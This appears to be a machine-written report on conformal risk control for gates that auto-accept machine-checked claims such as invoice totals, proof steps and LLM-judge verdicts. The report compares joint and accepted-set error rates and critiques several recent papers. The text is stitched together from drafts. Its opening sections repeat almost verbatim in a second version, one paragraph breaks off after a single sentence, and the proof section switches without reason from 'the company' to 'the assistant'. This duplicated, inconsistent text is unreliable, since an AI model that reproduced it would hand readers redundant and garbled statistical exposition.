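# Conformal Risk Control for Auto-Accepting Machine-Checked Claims

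## The acceptance gate and the three error rates it can certify

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting of an automatic system, usually a threshold, so that the system's expected error stays below a level the user set in advance. It is one of the distribution-free methods, which need a sample of labelled data but no theory of how the data arose or how the system works. An organisation can use these methods to decide which machine-checked claims to accept without anyone reading them.

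A claim here is any unit that somebody could accept or send for review, such as a factual statement in a chatbot's answer, a step in a mathematical proof, a language model's verdict on another model's output, or a total extracted from an invoice. Software produces claims far faster than people can read them, and accepting them all would let every error through, so many systems use a gate that accepts the claims that look safest and leaves the rest to people. The statistical problem is to estimate how many false claims get through the gate and how certain that estimate is.

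### How the gate works

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses a fictitious supplier invoice with a payable total of 71,522.50 rupees. Suppose a company's software reads the invoice and extracts that figure. The claim is "The payable total is 71,522.50". A second program, the checker, compares the claim with the page, perhaps adds up the line items, and produces a score, a single number that is higher when the claim looks more likely to be true.

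To set the acceptance threshold, the company takes a random sample of claims, called the calibration set, and asks people to establish which of them are true. It keeps this sample separate from anything used to train the software or the checker. A calibration rule then computes the threshold from the sample's scores and labels. The gate adds each new claim that scores at or above the threshold to the accepted set without human review, and sends the rest to a person.

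The certificate covers only the accepted set. The other claims go to reviewers, who, Lonkar points out, cost money and make mistakes. A reviewer may correct a machine error, approve it, or change something that was right. The calibration labels can also be wrong, so "true" in every guarantee below means true according to the people who supplied those labels.

Many checkers produce something that looks like a probability, but a program's stated confidence need not match how often it is right. Accepting everything above 0.98 without labelling any claims therefore does not guarantee a 2% error rate. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, complain that the confident mistakes of automated fact-checkers look exactly like their correct answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared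 two confidence scores for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. One was the largest output of the network's final layer, and the other measured how much the answer varied when they switched off random parts of the network. When they accepted the most confident 60% of images, about 10% of the accepted answers were wrong with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

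Calibration counts how many labelled claims above a given score threshold turned out to be false, rather than taking the score at face value. The score therefore only has to rank claims, and it could run from 0 to 1 or from −40 to 900. If it ranks them badly, the guarantee still holds, but the gate may be able to accept very few claims.

### Three ways to count the errors

In an example calibration set of 1,000 claims, 80 are false, so the base false rate, the share of false claims before filtering, is 8%. The table compares accepting every claim against applying each of two possible thresholds.

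| Rule | Accepted | False among them | Acceptance rate | Joint false-accept rate | Accepted-set false rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Loose threshold | 800 | 19 | 80% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Strict threshold | 600 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% | 2% |

The two error columns share a numerator and differ in what they divide it by. Write S for the score of a new claim and t for the threshold. Then:

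- joint false-accept rate = P(S ≥ t and the claim is false)
- accepted-set false rate = P(the claim is false, given that S ≥ t)

The joint rate is the fraction of all incoming claims, including those sent to people, that the gate falsely accepts. The accepted-set rate, also called selective risk, is the fraction of accepted claims that are false. The joint rate equals the accepted-set rate multiplied by the acceptance rate, so it never exceeds the accepted-set rate, and the gap between them widens as the gate accepts a smaller share of claims.

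This matters when somebody sets a target level, α. If α is 2%, the loose threshold meets it on the joint rate but misses it on the accepted-set rate, judging by the counts alone. "At most 2% errors" therefore allows either 800 or 600 automatic acceptances, depending on the denominator, which a summary can easily leave out. A useless checker can also meet a joint-rate target. With a base false rate of 8%, a joint target of 8% permits accepting everything, and a gate that accepts 1% of claims can never have a joint rate above 1%, even if every claim it accepts is false.

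I would not conclude that the joint rate is the wrong one to control.

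## The acceptance gate and the three error rates it can certify

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting of an automatic system, usually a threshold, so that the system's expected error stays below a level the user sets in advance. It is one of a family of distribution-free methods, which need a sample of labelled data but no theory of how the data arose or how the system works. An organisation can use these methods to decide which machine-checked claims to accept without anyone reading them.

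In this report, a claim is any unit that somebody could accept or send for review, such as a factual statement in a chatbot's answer, a step in a mathematical proof, a language model's verdict on another model's output, or a total extracted from an invoice. Software produces claims far faster than people can read them, so many systems use a gate that accepts the claims that look safest and leaves the rest to people. The statistical problem is to estimate how many false claims get through the gate and how certain that estimate is.

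### How the gate works

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses a fictitious supplier invoice with a payable total of 71,522.50 rupees. Suppose a company's software reads the invoice and extracts that figure, so the claim is "The payable total is 71,522.50". A separate program, the checker, compares the claim with the page, perhaps adds up the line items, and produces a single number, the score, which is higher when the claim looks more likely to be true.

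To set the score a claim needs for acceptance, the company takes a random sample of claims and asks people to establish which are true. It keeps this sample, called the calibration set, separate from anything it used to train the software or the checker. A calibration rule turns the sample's scores and labels into an acceptance threshold. The gate then adds each claim that scores at or above the threshold to the accepted set without human review, and sends the rest to a person.

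The certificate covers only the accepted claims. Reviewers decide the rest, and Lonkar points out that they are neither free nor infallible. A reviewer may correct a machine error, approve it, or change something that was already right. The people who label the calibration set can also make mistakes, so "true" in every guarantee below means true according to their labels.

Many checkers already produce a score that looks like a probability, but a program's stated confidence need not match how often it is right. Accepting every claim that scores above 0.98, without labelling any, therefore doesn't guarantee at most 2% errors. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, write that the confident mistakes of automated fact-checkers look just like their correct answers. Scores also differ a great deal in quality. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017),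 in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested two scores on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark: the largest output of the network's final layer, and a measure of how much the answer varied when they switched off random parts of the network. With 60% of the images accepted, about 10% of the accepted answers were wrong using the first score, and more than 20% using the second.

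Calibration counts how many labelled claims above a given threshold turned out to be false, instead of taking the score at face value. The score therefore only has to rank claims, and it can use any numerical scale. The guarantee holds even if the score ranks claims badly, but the gate may then be able to accept very few claims.

### Three ways to count the errors

If 80 of the 1,000 claims in a calibration set are false, the base false rate (the share of false claims before any filtering) is 8%. The table compares accepting every claim with applying each of two possible thresholds.

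| Rule | Accepted | False among them | Acceptance rate | Joint false-accept rate | Accepted-set false rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Loose threshold | 800 | 19 | 80% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Strict threshold | 600 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% | 2% |

The two error columns share a numerator and differ in what they divide it by. Write S for the score of a new claim and t for the threshold. Then:

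- joint false-accept rate = P(S ≥ t and the claim is false)
- accepted-set false rate = P(the claim is false, given that S ≥ t)

The joint rate is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of all incoming claims, including those that go to people. The accepted-set rate, also called selective risk, divides the same number by the number of accepted claims. The joint rate equals the accepted-set rate times the acceptance rate, so it never exceeds the accepted-set rate.

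The choice of rate matters once somebody sets a target level, α. If α is 2%, then judged by the counts alone, the loose threshold meets the target on the joint rate but misses it on the accepted-set rate. "At most 2% errors" therefore permits either 800 automatic acceptances or 600, depending on a denominator that a summary can easily omit. The joint rate can also make a useless checker look good. If 8% of claims are false, a joint target of 8% permits accepting everything, and a gate that accepts 1% of claims can never have a joint rate above 1%, even if every claim it accepts is false.

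The joint rate is still the natural quantity for someone who budgets for errors across a whole workflow and wants to know how many wrong totals per 1,000 invoices get paid without human review. Someone who sees only the accepted claims and has to rely on them needs the accepted-set rate, but that rate is an average over easy and borderline cases. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 200 claims, of which 7 are false. These claims, which are the nearest to the loose threshold, have an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 2.4% for the whole accepted set.

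The false discovery rate, or FDR, applies to a batch. Suppose a procedure looks at a day's claims together and selects R of them, of which V are false. Then:

- FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The E stands for the average over repeated batches, and the maximum in the denominator makes the fraction zero when the procedure selects nothing. This convention can make the FDR much lower than the accepted-set false rate. Suppose a poor checker leads to no selections on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth day five claims are selected, all false. The FDR is 10%, the average of nine zeros and a one, but the accepted-set false rate is 100%. With a fixed threshold and independent claims, the FDR equals the accepted-set false rate times the probability of accepting at least one claim, so the two are nearly equal for large batches with many acceptances but can differ substantially when acceptances are rare.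 Procedures that control the FDR usually select claims by comparing each new claim with calibration claims through conformal p-values.

### What "distribution-free" leaves as an assumption

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses "distribution-free" for guarantees that hold whatever distribution produced the data. The user doesn't have to assume a bell curve, a smooth relationship, or an underlying model that fits well. The guarantees also hold at every sample size, not only in the limit of infinite data.

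Exchangeability is the assumption that connects the labelled claims to the new ones. A sequence of claims is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pile. The second case fits a company that labels 1,000 random claims from a backlog and applies the gate to the rest.

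Exchangeability is enough because it makes every rank equally likely. If a new claim and the 1,000 calibration claims are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new claim's score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top ten is 10/1,001. This is true however accurate the checker is, even if its scores are random.

The assumption fails when a company calibrates on clean PDF invoices in spring and receives phone photographs in autumn. It can also fail through clustering, which is harder to notice. Lonkar notes that pages of one document, or invoices from one supplier, need not be independent observations, so a thousand fields from fifty documents may carry much less information than a thousand independent fields. The training data can come from anywhere, because *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues,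 2021) requires only that the calibration data and the new data share a distribution.

### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

Calibrating the gate on a sample of 1,000 claims yields a threshold t̂, which has a true error rate R(t̂) on future claims. A different sample would have produced a different threshold, so R(t̂) depends on chance. A guarantee can account for this in two ways.

- average guarantee: E[R(t̂)] ≤ α
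- high-probability guarantee: P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

An average guarantee bounds the mean error rate over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee of this kind. A high-probability guarantee limits the chance that calibration yields a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α. That limit is δ, the failure probability. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative δ, while Geifman and El-Yaniv used 0.1% in their experiments.

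Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates derive how much the error rate of split conformal prediction, the standard conformal method, varies from one calibration sample to the next. When scores do not tie, the error rate follows a Beta distribution with a mean of about α and a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration points. For a 2% target and 1,000 points, the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points, and a little under half of all calibration samples produce a true error rate above 2%, even though the average guarantee holds.

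An organisation that calibrates once and then runs its gate for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so a guarantee that holds only on average over possible samples gives it little assurance. It has reason to want the high-probability form, which is harder to satisfy. In the running example, suppose the company fixed the strict threshold before looking at the labels and then observed 12 false claims among 600 accepted, exactly 2%. A gate with a higher true rate could easily produce that result. With δ = 5%, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.2% on the accepted-set false rate. For the joint rate, 12 errors in 1,000 claims give a bound of about 1.9%. The company can therefore certify a 2% joint rate with this threshold, but not a 2% accepted-set rate.

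The choice of bound also matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate. For 1,000 claims and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which exceeds the 2% target, so no threshold would pass even with no errors. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound whenever each claim is either right or wrong.

Even if n accepted claims contain no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate among accepted claims is 1 − δ^(1/n), which falls as n grows but never reaches zero, as Lonkar also stresses. Certifying a 2% rate at δ = 5% takes at least 149 accepted and labelled claims, all of them correct. If the company also uses the same labels to choose the threshold, it must correct for that search, as methods that test thresholds in sequence do.

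The high-probability form usually also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove their version for independent draws from one distribution, because the distribution of the calibration scores has to approach the true distribution as the sample grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure that.

### Where the methods come from

The gate comes from the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the relevant probabilities are known. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the subject using learning theory and called it selective classification. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits them with the risk-coverage curve and with the now standard description of a selective model as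 a prediction function paired with a selection function. The curve plots the error among accepted items against the share accepted.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes several ways to choose a point on that curve. The cost-based approach assigns a penalty to each error and each rejection, while others constrain risk or coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought that people often cannot set such penalties sensibly, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead capped the selective risk and accepted as much as possible under that cap, an approach that *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the bounded-improvement model. An acceptance gate with a target level on its accepted-set false rate follows this model.

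Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a finite-sample guarantee. Their algorithm sorts the labelled items by score and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each step it computes the exact binomial bound on the accepted-set error, dividing δ by the number of steps so that the guarantee holds across the whole search. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that was about 93.5% accurate and roughly 5,000 labelled images for calibration. With a 2% error target, the gate accepted 84.7% of the held-out images and erred on 1.5% of those. Tightening the target to 1% reduced acceptance to 78.6%, with an error of 0.9%. These conditions favor the method because the classifier is accurate, there are thousands of labels, and the test images come from the same source as the calibration images.

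Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction separately from the late 1990s and set out its mathematics in a 2005 book. Papadopoulos and colleagues described the split version in 2002. Conformal prediction handles doubt by returning a set of candidates instead of one prediction, and the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. The conformal literature calls that probability "coverage", but in selective classification "coverage" means the acceptance rate. The high-probability guarantees go back further, to the tolerance regions that statisticians studied in the 1940s.

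*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) combines the two lines of work. It treats marginal risk, which corresponds to the joint rate, and selective risk as separate targets and offers finite-sample guarantees for both.

### Statistical certificates and formal proofs

"Machine-checked" has an older meaning in logic and computer science, where a program verifies every step of a formal proof. That guarantee has no α or δ and doesn't depend on a calibration sample. If a solver establishes that a formula follows from its premises, it follows in every case the specification covers.

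Kekatos and colleagues stress that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it received, not to the sentence a person wrote. If software mistranslates "unemployment fell last year" by picking the wrong population or the wrong twelve months, the proof can be valid and the claim still false. They consider this worse than having no certificate, because a valid proof survives scrutiny that a prediction without a proof would not.

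Unlike a proof, a statistical certificate needs only labels, not a formal account of what makes a claim true, so it can cover claims that nobody knows how to formalise. But it tolerates errors by design. A gate with a true accepted-set false rate of 2% lets through about 12 false claims in every 600 it accepts, and it does not identify them. Kekatos and colleagues decline to rank either kind of guarantee above the other. They propose using proofs where somebody can write a specification and conformal methods elsewhere, and stating explicitly which claims each covers.

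Their own survey shows how carefully that statement must be worded. It summarises conformal prediction as a threshold that, under exchangeability, keeps the error among accepted items below a limit with probability 1 − α. Read literally, this is a high-probability guarantee on the accepted-set error rate, but exchangeability supports only ordinary conformal coverage, which holds on average.

In practice, a single system often combines the two kinds of assurance. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin, a tool that translates financial claims into formulas and passes them to a solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. The solver's deductions are proofs, but the count of zero accepted claims is a test result for the whole pipeline, including the translation. If the 600 were independent draws from the false claims submitted to the tool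 in use, the binomial calculation would put the share of false claims it accepts below about 0.5%, at δ = 5%. This share differs from the earlier error rates because its denominator is the number of false claims. In the running example, it is 12 out of 80, or 15%, at the same strict threshold that gives an accepted-set false rate of 2%.

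## Proof steps and the share of all items falsely accepted

When a language model writes a mathematical derivation, any step may be wrong. Checking every step uses up much of the time the model saved, but an unchecked error can invalidate the steps that build on it. In *Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel propose CRC-Derive, a workflow that accepts steps scoring above a threshold and flags the rest. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control, using at least 185 steps that people have marked as right or wrong.

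Karuturi and colleagues control what they call the false acceptance rate, which they describe as the expected "fraction of incorrect steps passed to the researcher". The abstract doesn't make clear whether this is a fraction of all claims, accepted claims or false claims. With the loose threshold of the running example, the 19 false acceptances are 1.9% of all claims, 2.4% of accepted claims and 24% of false claims. The share of all claims is the most likely meaning, because the standard theorem bounds it directly and other gates based on the theorem use it. The theorem can also bound the share of false claims if the calibration set contains only false steps, but it cannot bound the share of accepted claims.

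### The theorem and its proof

Angelopoulos and colleagues start from a setting that runs from lax to cautious, and a loss, which is a number for how badly the system did on one item. The loss must have a known maximum and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. For an acceptance gate, the setting is the threshold t, and the loss on claim i is:

- Lᵢ(t) = 1 if claim i is false and scores at least t, and 0 otherwise

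The expected value of this loss is the joint false-accept rate. The loss is monotone: it never increases as the company raises the threshold. A false claim that used to pass may now fail, which changes its loss from 1 to 0, but a claim that already failed cannot start passing. A true claim has a loss of 0 at every threshold.

Suppose the company lists its possible thresholds in advance, ending with one too high for any claim to reach. Let F(t) be the number of false claims that score at least t among the n calibration claims. The company uses the lowest threshold on the list for which:

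- (F(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

If no threshold satisfies this, the gate accepts nothing. The theorem states that when the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable, the probability that the gate accepts the new claim and the claim is false is at most α. This guarantee holds on average. *CARE* (2026), which applies the theorem to invented statements in medical summaries, uses the same formula and tries settings in steps of 0.01.

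The proof compares the company's threshold, t̂, with a threshold t* that nobody could compute in practice, because it depends on the new claim's score and whether that claim is true. This second threshold is the lowest at which false acceptances make up at most α of the n + 1 claims, counting the n calibration claims and the new one. The new claim can add at most one false acceptance, and the company's formula already adds one. Every threshold that passes the company's test therefore also meets the condition for t*, so t̂ is at least as high as t*. Since the loss never rises with the threshold, the new claim's loss at t̂ is no larger than its loss at t*.

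The assistant's threshold t* depends only on which claims are in the pile, not on which one is new. Under exchangeability, the new claim is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t* is the average loss over the pile. The assistant chose t* so that this average is at most α.

The proof requires monotonicity only once, to get from t* to t̂. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a non-monotone loss, the same rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. The accepted-set false rate is not monotone, because a higher threshold can remove true claims and leave false ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for such cases that loosen as the algorithm becomes less stable.

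In the running example with a target of 2%, the loose threshold gives (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 20/1,001, which is just under 2%. It therefore passes, even though 2.4% of the accepted calibration claims are false, but it would fail with one more false acceptance. A company that wanted the high-probability form could not use this threshold, because the exact binomial bound on its joint rate at δ = 5% is about 2.8%.

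The rule also tends to produce an error rate close to the maximum allowed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when the draws are independent, the scores are continuous, and the maximum loss is 1. With 1,000 labels and a 2% target, the expected rate is therefore between 1.8% and 2%, unless the gate can accept everything and still meet the target. They tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels the outline missed. With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

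Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CRC-Router*, apply the "accepted and wrong" loss to chest X-rays. For each of 14 possible findings, a small model estimates the chance that the main system's prediction is wrong, and a threshold on that estimate decides whether to accept the prediction or send it for further review. They trained the small model on half of their calibration data and set the threshold on the other half, with a target of at most 5% of all predictions being both accepted and wrong. For infiltration, accepting every prediction gave an error rate of 21.9%, and the threshold reduced the accepted-and-wrong share to 3.5%. For hernia, the share was 1.1% with or without the threshold. That figure is much less reassuring than it looks, because hernias are rare and a system that never reported one would be wrong only as often as they occur.

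### From single steps to whole proofs

Karuturi and colleagues extend their guarantee from steps to complete proofs with a Bonferroni correction. If a proof has m steps and the gate tests each at level α/m, the probability that it accepts at least one false step is at most m × α/m = α. The steps can depend on each other in any way, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. But the guarantee must still hold for each step, which requires exchangeable data, and steps written in sequence may not be exchangeable. The workflow includes a separate online method for that case. Labelling many steps from a few proofs also brings back the clustering problem.

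The correction requires many labelled steps. Even with no false acceptances, 185 labelled steps cannot certify a joint rate below 1/186, or about 0.54% per step. The best possible guarantee is therefore about 5.4% for a ten-step proof and 10.8% for a twenty-step proof. Certifying a twenty-step proof at 5% requires a level of 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 labelled steps, even if the threshold accepts no false ones.

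The abstract doesn't explain where the number 185 comes from or which target it suits. It matches Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²) = 184.4 observations to estimate a rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, though this may be a coincidence. If Hoeffding's inequality is the source, "185 suffices" refers to a coarse estimate and isn't a recommended sample size for a 1% or 2% error rate.

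A guarantee on whole proofs would still be useful, because uncalibrated judges make many mistakes on them. *LemmaBench* (2026) measures how well language models prove research-level lemmas, using other language models as judges. Human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that a judge had accepted, so 17% to 33% were wrong. In a variant of the experiment, the judge gave a verdict on each step and accepted a proof only if every step passed. This combines steps in the same way as CRC-Derive, but without a calibrated threshold.

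### Ten researchers and a hundred tasks

Karuturi and colleagues also ran a study in which ten machine-learning researchers worked through 100 derivation tasks. Compared with checking everything by hand, CRC-Derive reduced the time to a correct proof by 41% and the number of propagated errors by 77%. They report p-values of 4.8 × 10⁻²⁹ for time and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for errors. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if CRC-Derive made no difference.

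The first p-value is plausible only if the observations in the test were tasks rather than researchers. A paired t-test on 100 tasks reaches it when the average saving is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the savings. With ten researchers as the observations, the average saving would have to be more than 1,100 times the standard deviation, which is far too large for any study of people.

The 100 tasks are probably not independent, because the same ten people did them. Someone who is quick to trust the gate will save time on every task, while a sceptic will save little on any. If each researcher did ten tasks, and the savings on any two tasks by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. A simple test that treats people as the unit is to count how many of them got faster. If all ten did, the p-value would be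 about 0.002, which is still good evidence that the workflow saves time for researchers like these. The p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻²⁹ greatly overstates the strength of that evidence.

The study also doesn't test the guarantee. It compares review using the checker with unassisted review, so the benefit could come from pointing people to suspicious steps, whether or not anyone calibrated the checker's threshold. Measuring what calibration adds would require a third group using the same checker with an arbitrary threshold.

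### Meeting the target by accepting less

Suppose 400 of 1,000 calibration claims are false, the target is 10%, and the checker assigns scores at random. About 40% of the accepted claims will be false at any threshold. The company raises the threshold until the gate accepts 250 claims, 99 of them false. The formula gives (99 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 100/1,001, just below 10%, so the threshold passes.

The guarantee is valid, but about 40% of the claims accepted without review are false, the same proportion as before the company installed the gate. The gate met its target only by sending three quarters of the claims to human reviewers. Those 750 claims include the other 301 false ones, and any that the reviewers miss will add to the errors.

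The rule can also be too lenient, even with a perfect checker. Such a checker would rank all 600 true claims above all 400 false ones, so the company could accept exactly the true ones. But the rule takes the lowest threshold that passes, so it would also accept 99 false claims, and 14% of the 699 accepted claims would be false. Because the loss is monotone, any threshold above t̂ keeps the guarantee, even one that the company picks after looking at the calibration data. A company with a good checker therefore has good reason to set its threshold well above t̂.

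A certificate on the accepted-set rate would have exposed the useless checker, because no threshold would have passed. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, 2026) gives a real example of a gate that accepted nothing. The checker translates answers to mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and the score depends on what Lean can prove. With a small translation model, Lean proved too little, and the more conservative version of the certificate accepted nothing in any of 20 resamplings of the data. With a translation model specialised for proofs, the gate could operate in 17 of the 20, accepting about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy. Taking the most common of several answers from the language model, with no gate, was already 91% accurate. The gate therefore reduced the error rate from 9% to 2%,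 but accepted only about half of the problems.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, openly discusses what a joint-rate certificate leaves out. In the paper's application, each security alert needs a label for the attacker's technique, and a wrong label can send the response team after the wrong problem. A language model gives each technique a probability, and calibration turns these probabilities into a set of plausible techniques. If the set contains exactly one technique, the system applies that label automatically. Otherwise, an analyst decides. An automatic label can be wrong only if the true technique is missing from the set, and calibration keeps the probability of that below α.

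Li tested six language models on three datasets with four targets between 1% and 20%, a total of 72 configurations. Li ran each configuration on five random splits of the data, using 200 calibration alerts. In 65 of the 72, the share of all alerts with a wrong automatic label stayed within the target on all five splits. With a 5% target, the system labelled an average of 83.4% of alerts automatically and correctly.

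The seven failures don't contradict the theorem, which only limits the average. The theorem alone would suggest fewer than 65 successes. With 200 labels and a 5% target, the true rate at which sets miss the right technique varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If wrong automatic labels were as common as the target allowed, roughly half of the splits would exceed it, and few configurations would pass five times. In most configurations, wrong automatic labels must therefore have been rarer than the target allowed. One reason is that an alert goes to an analyst when its set is empty or contains two wrong techniques. These misses count toward the error allowance but don't cause wrong automatic labels.

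Li states that the certificate does not bound the error rate among the automatic labels. Li came to the problem when a conventional machine-learning model met its target by labelling no alerts. The failure was a fluke that Li could not reproduce in 20 further training runs, but the theorem permits it for any model.

The remedy is to require a minimum acceptance rate, ρ, as well. If the joint rate is at most α and the gate accepts at least a share ρ of the claims, dividing the first by the second gives:

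- accepted-set false rate ≤ α/ρ

With α = 5% and ρ = 80%, at most 6.25% of the accepted claims are false. Checking the acceptance rate requires new claims but no labels, because it only involves counting how many pass a fixed threshold. If the loose threshold of the running example accepted 800 of 1,000 new claims, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true acceptance rate above 76% with 95% confidence, and α/ρ would be about 2.6%. For the useless checker, with 250 of 1,000 accepted, the same calculation gives an α/ρ of 47%, which is too high to justify using it.

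Li acknowledges a gap in this remedy. The limit on the joint rate holds only on average, so an unlucky calibration sample can push the rate above α, and then α/ρ is not a bound. Closing the gap requires a high-probability bound on the joint rate too.

### What counts as a false claim

Sending more claims to people can lower the measured error rate without improving the checker, and so can relaxing the definition of a correct answer, as Li describes. The underlying system's errors fall into three groups: those the gate accepts, those it sends to people, and those that a looser definition no longer counts as errors. In the running example, the gate with the loose threshold accepts 19 of the 80 false claims and sends the other 61 to people, and none are removed by redefinition. If the company decided to count an invoice total within ten rupees of the printed figure as correct, some of the 19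 might no longer be errors, and the gate could accept more claims under the same target. Li's own labels come from the datasets' attack categories through a fixed translation table, and no analyst assigned them independently.

Mistranslation is the weak point of formal proofs, so somebody also has to judge whether a formal statement means the same as the original text. Bourigault audited the small translation model's machine-checked proofs by hand and found that only about 43% were faithful to the problem.

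People also disagree about what "faithful" means. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 Lean statements from the ConsistencyCheck benchmark in their paper on *FYAN*, a system that translates mathematical documents into Lean. Experts had labelled 150 of the statements consistent with the original text and 150 inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter rule, under which a statement is consistent only if it restates the text, apart from differences that a reader can resolve at a glance. They changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way. Under a stricter rule, a label would change from inconsistent to consistent only if the experts had plainly mislabelled the statement.

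Eight of the 56 are not equivalent to the text, and one of these is vacuously true because its assumptions contradict each other. Another 12 depend on a reading or an assumption that the text does not state. The remaining 36 are equivalent to the text, but showing this takes a mathematical argument. One disputed statement concerns operators on a complex inner-product space, and its Lean version adds the assumption that the space has finite dimension. The experts accepted the statement because the textbook it comes from assumes this throughout. Zhao and colleagues reject it because the exercise itself doesn't mention the assumption. Both positions are reasonable, and what a certificate means depends on which one is adopted.

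Zhao and colleagues tested two automatic judges on these statements. The direct judge is a language model that gives a single verdict, and the audit compares the text with the Lean statement piece by piece. The table shows what the conformal formula gives for their results. The judges' verdicts are the same under both sets of labels.

| Judge | Accepted | False, original labels | False, new labels | (F + 1)/(n + 1), original | (F + 1)/(n + 1), new |
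|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 169 | 27 | 75 | 9.3% | 25.2% |
| Audit | 130 | 19 | 46 | 6.6% | 15.6% |

At a 10% target, both judges pass under the original labels but fail under the new ones. The share of the direct judge's acceptances that are false rises from 16% to 44%. These rates would not apply to ordinary use, because half of the benchmark's items are inconsistent by design. The new labels also aren't neutral, since Zhao and colleagues built the audit around the same strict rule. But hardly anyone would defend the eight statements that are not equivalent to the text. If only those are relabeled, the direct judge could have as many as 35 false acceptances, for a value of 12%, so it might still fail.

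Small samples make this worse. With CRC-Derive's 185 labelled steps and a 2% target, the formula allows at most two false acceptances, so a disagreement over one step can change the threshold. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not reveal or correct labelling errors that lean in one direction. In the running example, people marked 781 of the 800 accepted claims as true. If they missed a mistake in 1% of those, the gate accepted about 27 false claims instead of 19, and its joint rate was 2.7%, above the 2% target.

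## LLM judges that escalate and a high-confidence bound on accepted errors

Someone who relies on claims accepted using a single calibration needs a high-probability upper bound on the fraction of those claims that are false. A company can get this bound by testing each threshold before using it.

LLM judges, language models that evaluate the outputs of other models, are a natural application. A judge typically reads a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the problem of comparing a million such pairs, far too many for people to read. The claim is the judge's verdict, such as "answer A is better than answer B", and it counts as true if it matches the human choice, or the majority choice where several people labelled the pair.

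In their system, a cheap judge gives a verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The system guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, at least a share 1 − α of the verdicts given agree with people, so the accepted-set false rate is at most α.

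### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest score for a verdict is the probability the judge model assigns to it. Jung and colleagues found that this probability is far too high on preference questions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat-assistant answers, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence in words and numbers did no better.

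The paper's alternative, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel of human labellers. Suppose five people have each labelled five example pairs. The system prompts the judge five times on the new pair, each time showing it one person's examples and asking how that person would choose. The system then averages the five sets of probabilities. The answer with the higher average becomes the verdict, and that average is the score. If the simulated people disagree, the score is low.

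For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap from 22 points to under 10. It also improved the ranking, which is all that calibration uses. The chance that a random correct verdict scored above a random wrong one rose from 64% to 72%. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, it rose from 46%, worse than a coin toss, to 63%.

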